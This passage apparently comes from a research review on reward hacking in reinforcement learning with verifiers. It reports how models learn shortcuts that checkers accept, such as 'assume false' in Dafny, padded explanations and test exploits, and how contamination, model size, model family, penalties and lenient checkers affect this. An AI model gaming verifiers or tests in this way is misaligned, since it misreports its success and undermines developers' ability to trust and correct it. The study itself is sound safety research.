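The share of cheats in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated on less than 20% of attempts after fine-tuning on the large set, which contained 190 cheats. A second experiment used sets of only 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. After fine-tuning on these, the model's cheating rate reached about 80%, even when only 100 of the solutions were cheats. Honest examples may even reduce cheating. Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60% of puzzles after reinforcement learning alone, but levelled off at about 19% when it was first fine-tuned on the set with 5% cheats.

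The evidence on contaminated data therefore shows a clear rise. This matters for provers that, like DeepSeek's, learn from their own accepted proofs.

### When a shortcut and a correct answer earn the same reward

A verifier reward pays the same for a real proof as for a shortcut that the verifier accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out which of the two training then favours. In their simplest case, a model has three possible responses to one problem: a correct answer, a shortcut and a response that the checker rejects. The model has a separate adjustable score for each response. If *c* is the probability of the correct answer and *h* the probability of the shortcut, training changes the odds between them at the rate

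d/d*t* ln(*h*/*c*) = (1 − *c* − *h*)(*h* − *c*)

The first factor, the probability of a rejected response, is positive, so the sign depends on *h* − *c*. The accepted response that is already more likely gains on the other, because the model samples it more often and so training reinforces it more often.

Suppose the model starts with a 5% chance of the correct answer and a 10% chance of the shortcut. Solving the equations gives this course of training:

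| Accepted in total | Correct | Shortcut | Spurious-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (start) | 5% | 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 12% | 38% | 76% |
| 94% | 9% | 85% | 90% |
| 99% | 4% | 95% | 96% |

If the starting chances are reversed, the correct answer ends at 95% and the shortcut at 4%. If they start equal, they stay equal. In the case shown, the correct answer also becomes more common at first, so a developer who checked only the early part of the run would see real progress.

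In an actual model, all responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that favours one also affects the others. Moya and colleagues show that the shortcut's share of accepted responses then grows when

(*s*ₕ − *s*꜀) · (*s*꜀ − *s*ₙ) + *q*‖*s*ₕ − *s*꜀‖² > 0

Here *q* is that share, and *s*ₕ, *s*꜀ and *s*ₙ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of shortcuts, correct answers and rejected responses. Each gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises its log-probability fastest. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour shortcuts over correct answers. For example, learning to write Dafny that compiles might help a model submit `assume false` more than it helps the model find a loop invariant. The second term is never negative, and it grows as shortcuts become more common. If the first term is negative enough, correct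 answers become more likely relative to shortcuts even when shortcuts are common.

Shortcuts can therefore overtake correct answers even when they start out less common. In one set of simulations by Moya and colleagues, correct answers kept increasing when shortcuts began as 10% of accepted responses, but rose and then fell when shortcuts began as 30%. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen2 model on equal numbers of correct answers and shortcuts for a digit-replacement task, then trained it with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After this training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's test answers, but only 2.2% of all test answers were right. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of test answers were right.

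How common a shortcut becomes also depends on how many problems it works on. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training lowered this share to 2.5%, because that answer was penalised on all the other problems. When a single wrong answer worked on all 64, the share averaged 16% after training, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs. A higher learning rate raised it by 60 percentage points. By this reasoning, `assume false`, which works in any Dafny program, should spread more easily than `result := 0`, which works only with certain weak specifications, though nobody seems to have tested this on a prover.

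Rewarding cheating less than honest success can make it less common. Khalifa and colleagues repeated the contaminated Qwen2.5-7B run with penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for cheating. Cheating fell below 20%, and honest success continued to improve. Ma and colleagues' experiments lack this comparison of the same model trained on the same data with and without a penalty. Even with the largest penalty, a cheat still earned 0.25 and an honest failure earned nothing, so cheating can decline even when it scores higher than failure. This probably depends on the model being able to solve many of the problems, because otherwise cheating is still the best-scoring attempt.

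### Model size and reasoning effort

Helff and colleagues also ran their train tasks on existing models. The first column of numbers below comes from their results, and the other two are estimates based on their rounded accuracy figures.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Spurious-pass rate | Shortcuts as a share of tasks not honestly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 0.5% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 9% | 40% |
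| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 44% | 69% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 3% | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Eight other models took no shortcuts. As far as Helff and colleagues could tell, these models had not trained with this kind of reward, but the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

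Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model took by far the most shortcuts and the largest, GPT-5, took very few. This is partly because GPT-5 solved more tasks, so it had fewer failures that a shortcut could hide. But it also took shortcuts on a much smaller share of the tasks it failed to solve. The comparison is rough because effort settings are stated only for GPT-5 mini.

Increasing reasoning effort had the opposite effect. GPT-5 mini solved more tasks honestly and also took more shortcuts, perhaps because it found more ways to pass when it searched longer. More than 90% of all shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks.

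*Countdown-Code* doesn't establish whether larger models cheat more, because the training method varied with model size. After contaminated fine-tuning, the worst cheating was in Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But Khalifa and colleagues trained only a small add-on for the 7B and 8B models, using a method called LoRA, while they updated all the parameters of the 3B and 4B models. The two models that learned to cheat without any contamination were a 3B and a 7B.

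A cleaner comparison shows no trend with model size. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters answered medical questions, and a weak language model graded each answer against a list of criteria. At the first checkpoint, a panel of reference graders judged about 39% of the credit newly given by the weak grader to be undeserved. That share rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three sizes.

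The limited evidence from formal verification suggests that shortcuts become less common as models get larger. In *Re:Form*, with the plain verifier reward, the share of verified specifications that failed the strength test dropped from 78% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest. DeepSeek's known `apply?` proofs on PutnamBench came from its 7B model, not the 671B one. Overall, the results show no clear pattern by size. A more capable model fails less often, so it has less need for shortcuts, but it may also be better at finding loopholes. Which effect is larger could depend on the task. None of the experiments compares sizes among the much stronger models of late 2026.

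### Model family

The research group EleutherAI found it surprisingly hard to make models cheat through reinforcement learning. *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, and each problem included a hint from which a model could work out the loophole. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of what EleutherAI counted as cheating was honest programs with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

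EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit about 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Qwen3. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the larger GPT-OSS 120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, learned to cheat reliably through reinforcement learning.

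In a follow-up, EleutherAI tracked GPT-OSS 20B during this kind of fine-tuning. The rate at which it used unfamiliar exploits rose from 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last one measured. For 35 of the 56 exploits at an early checkpoint (about 63%), the model's reasoning contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 17% of 192 exploits later. The first exploits therefore looked accidental, much like the careless edits early in Ma and colleagues' training, although GPT-OSS 20B was learning from examples of cheating rather than from a reward.

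Qwen3 isn't resistant in general. The small models in *SimHack* came to cheat on most attempts, and so did Qwen3-8B in *Countdown-Code*. Llama models varied too. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated after the contaminated fine-tuning that strongly affected Qwen2.5-7B, but the smaller Llama-3.2-3B could reach a cheating rate of 80%. Model families differ, sometimes greatly, but none is consistently safer. This limits how far some published rates for verified code apply, because Tan, Ma and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues all trained Qwen models.

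### Checkers that err towards acceptance

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers that score too generously with checkers that score too harshly. The researchers trained models with about 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role. The researchers could compute exactly which features had determined the decision, so they had a true score for every explanation, whichever checker they used for the reward.

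One lenient checker gave an explanation full credit if the features it cited were enough to settle the decision, even if it also cited irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, it went from citing about 5 of 10 features to almost 9. In another, the checker's score reached 0.94 on held-out cases while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with an exact checker raised the true score to 0.87.

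Harsh checkers also did harm. When a checker misread each feature's status 15% of the time, it mostly scored explanations too low, and the true score ended at 0.65–0.68. But the score it reported also fell, so a developer would have known something was wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues estimated that generous errors did 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones, after adjusting for how often each checker scored the worse of two explanations higher and for how many training steps had any effect. A second set of runs gave an estimate of 3.2, with an uncertainty range from 1.0 to 10.5, so the evidence that generous errors do more damage is stronger than the evidence for how much more.

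The padding checker also did much less harm in the repeat runs (0.02–0.10 points) than in the original ones (0.22). In one repeat run, the model Phi-3.5-mini lost almost nothing until the researchers gave it more preliminary fine-tuning, which made it better at the task. It then learned the padding trick, so a model may need some skill before it can exploit a checker.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend choosing a checker that errs towards rejection when an exact one isn't available. In Lean, this would mean giving no reward during training to proofs that use `native_decide`, even though most of them are probably valid.
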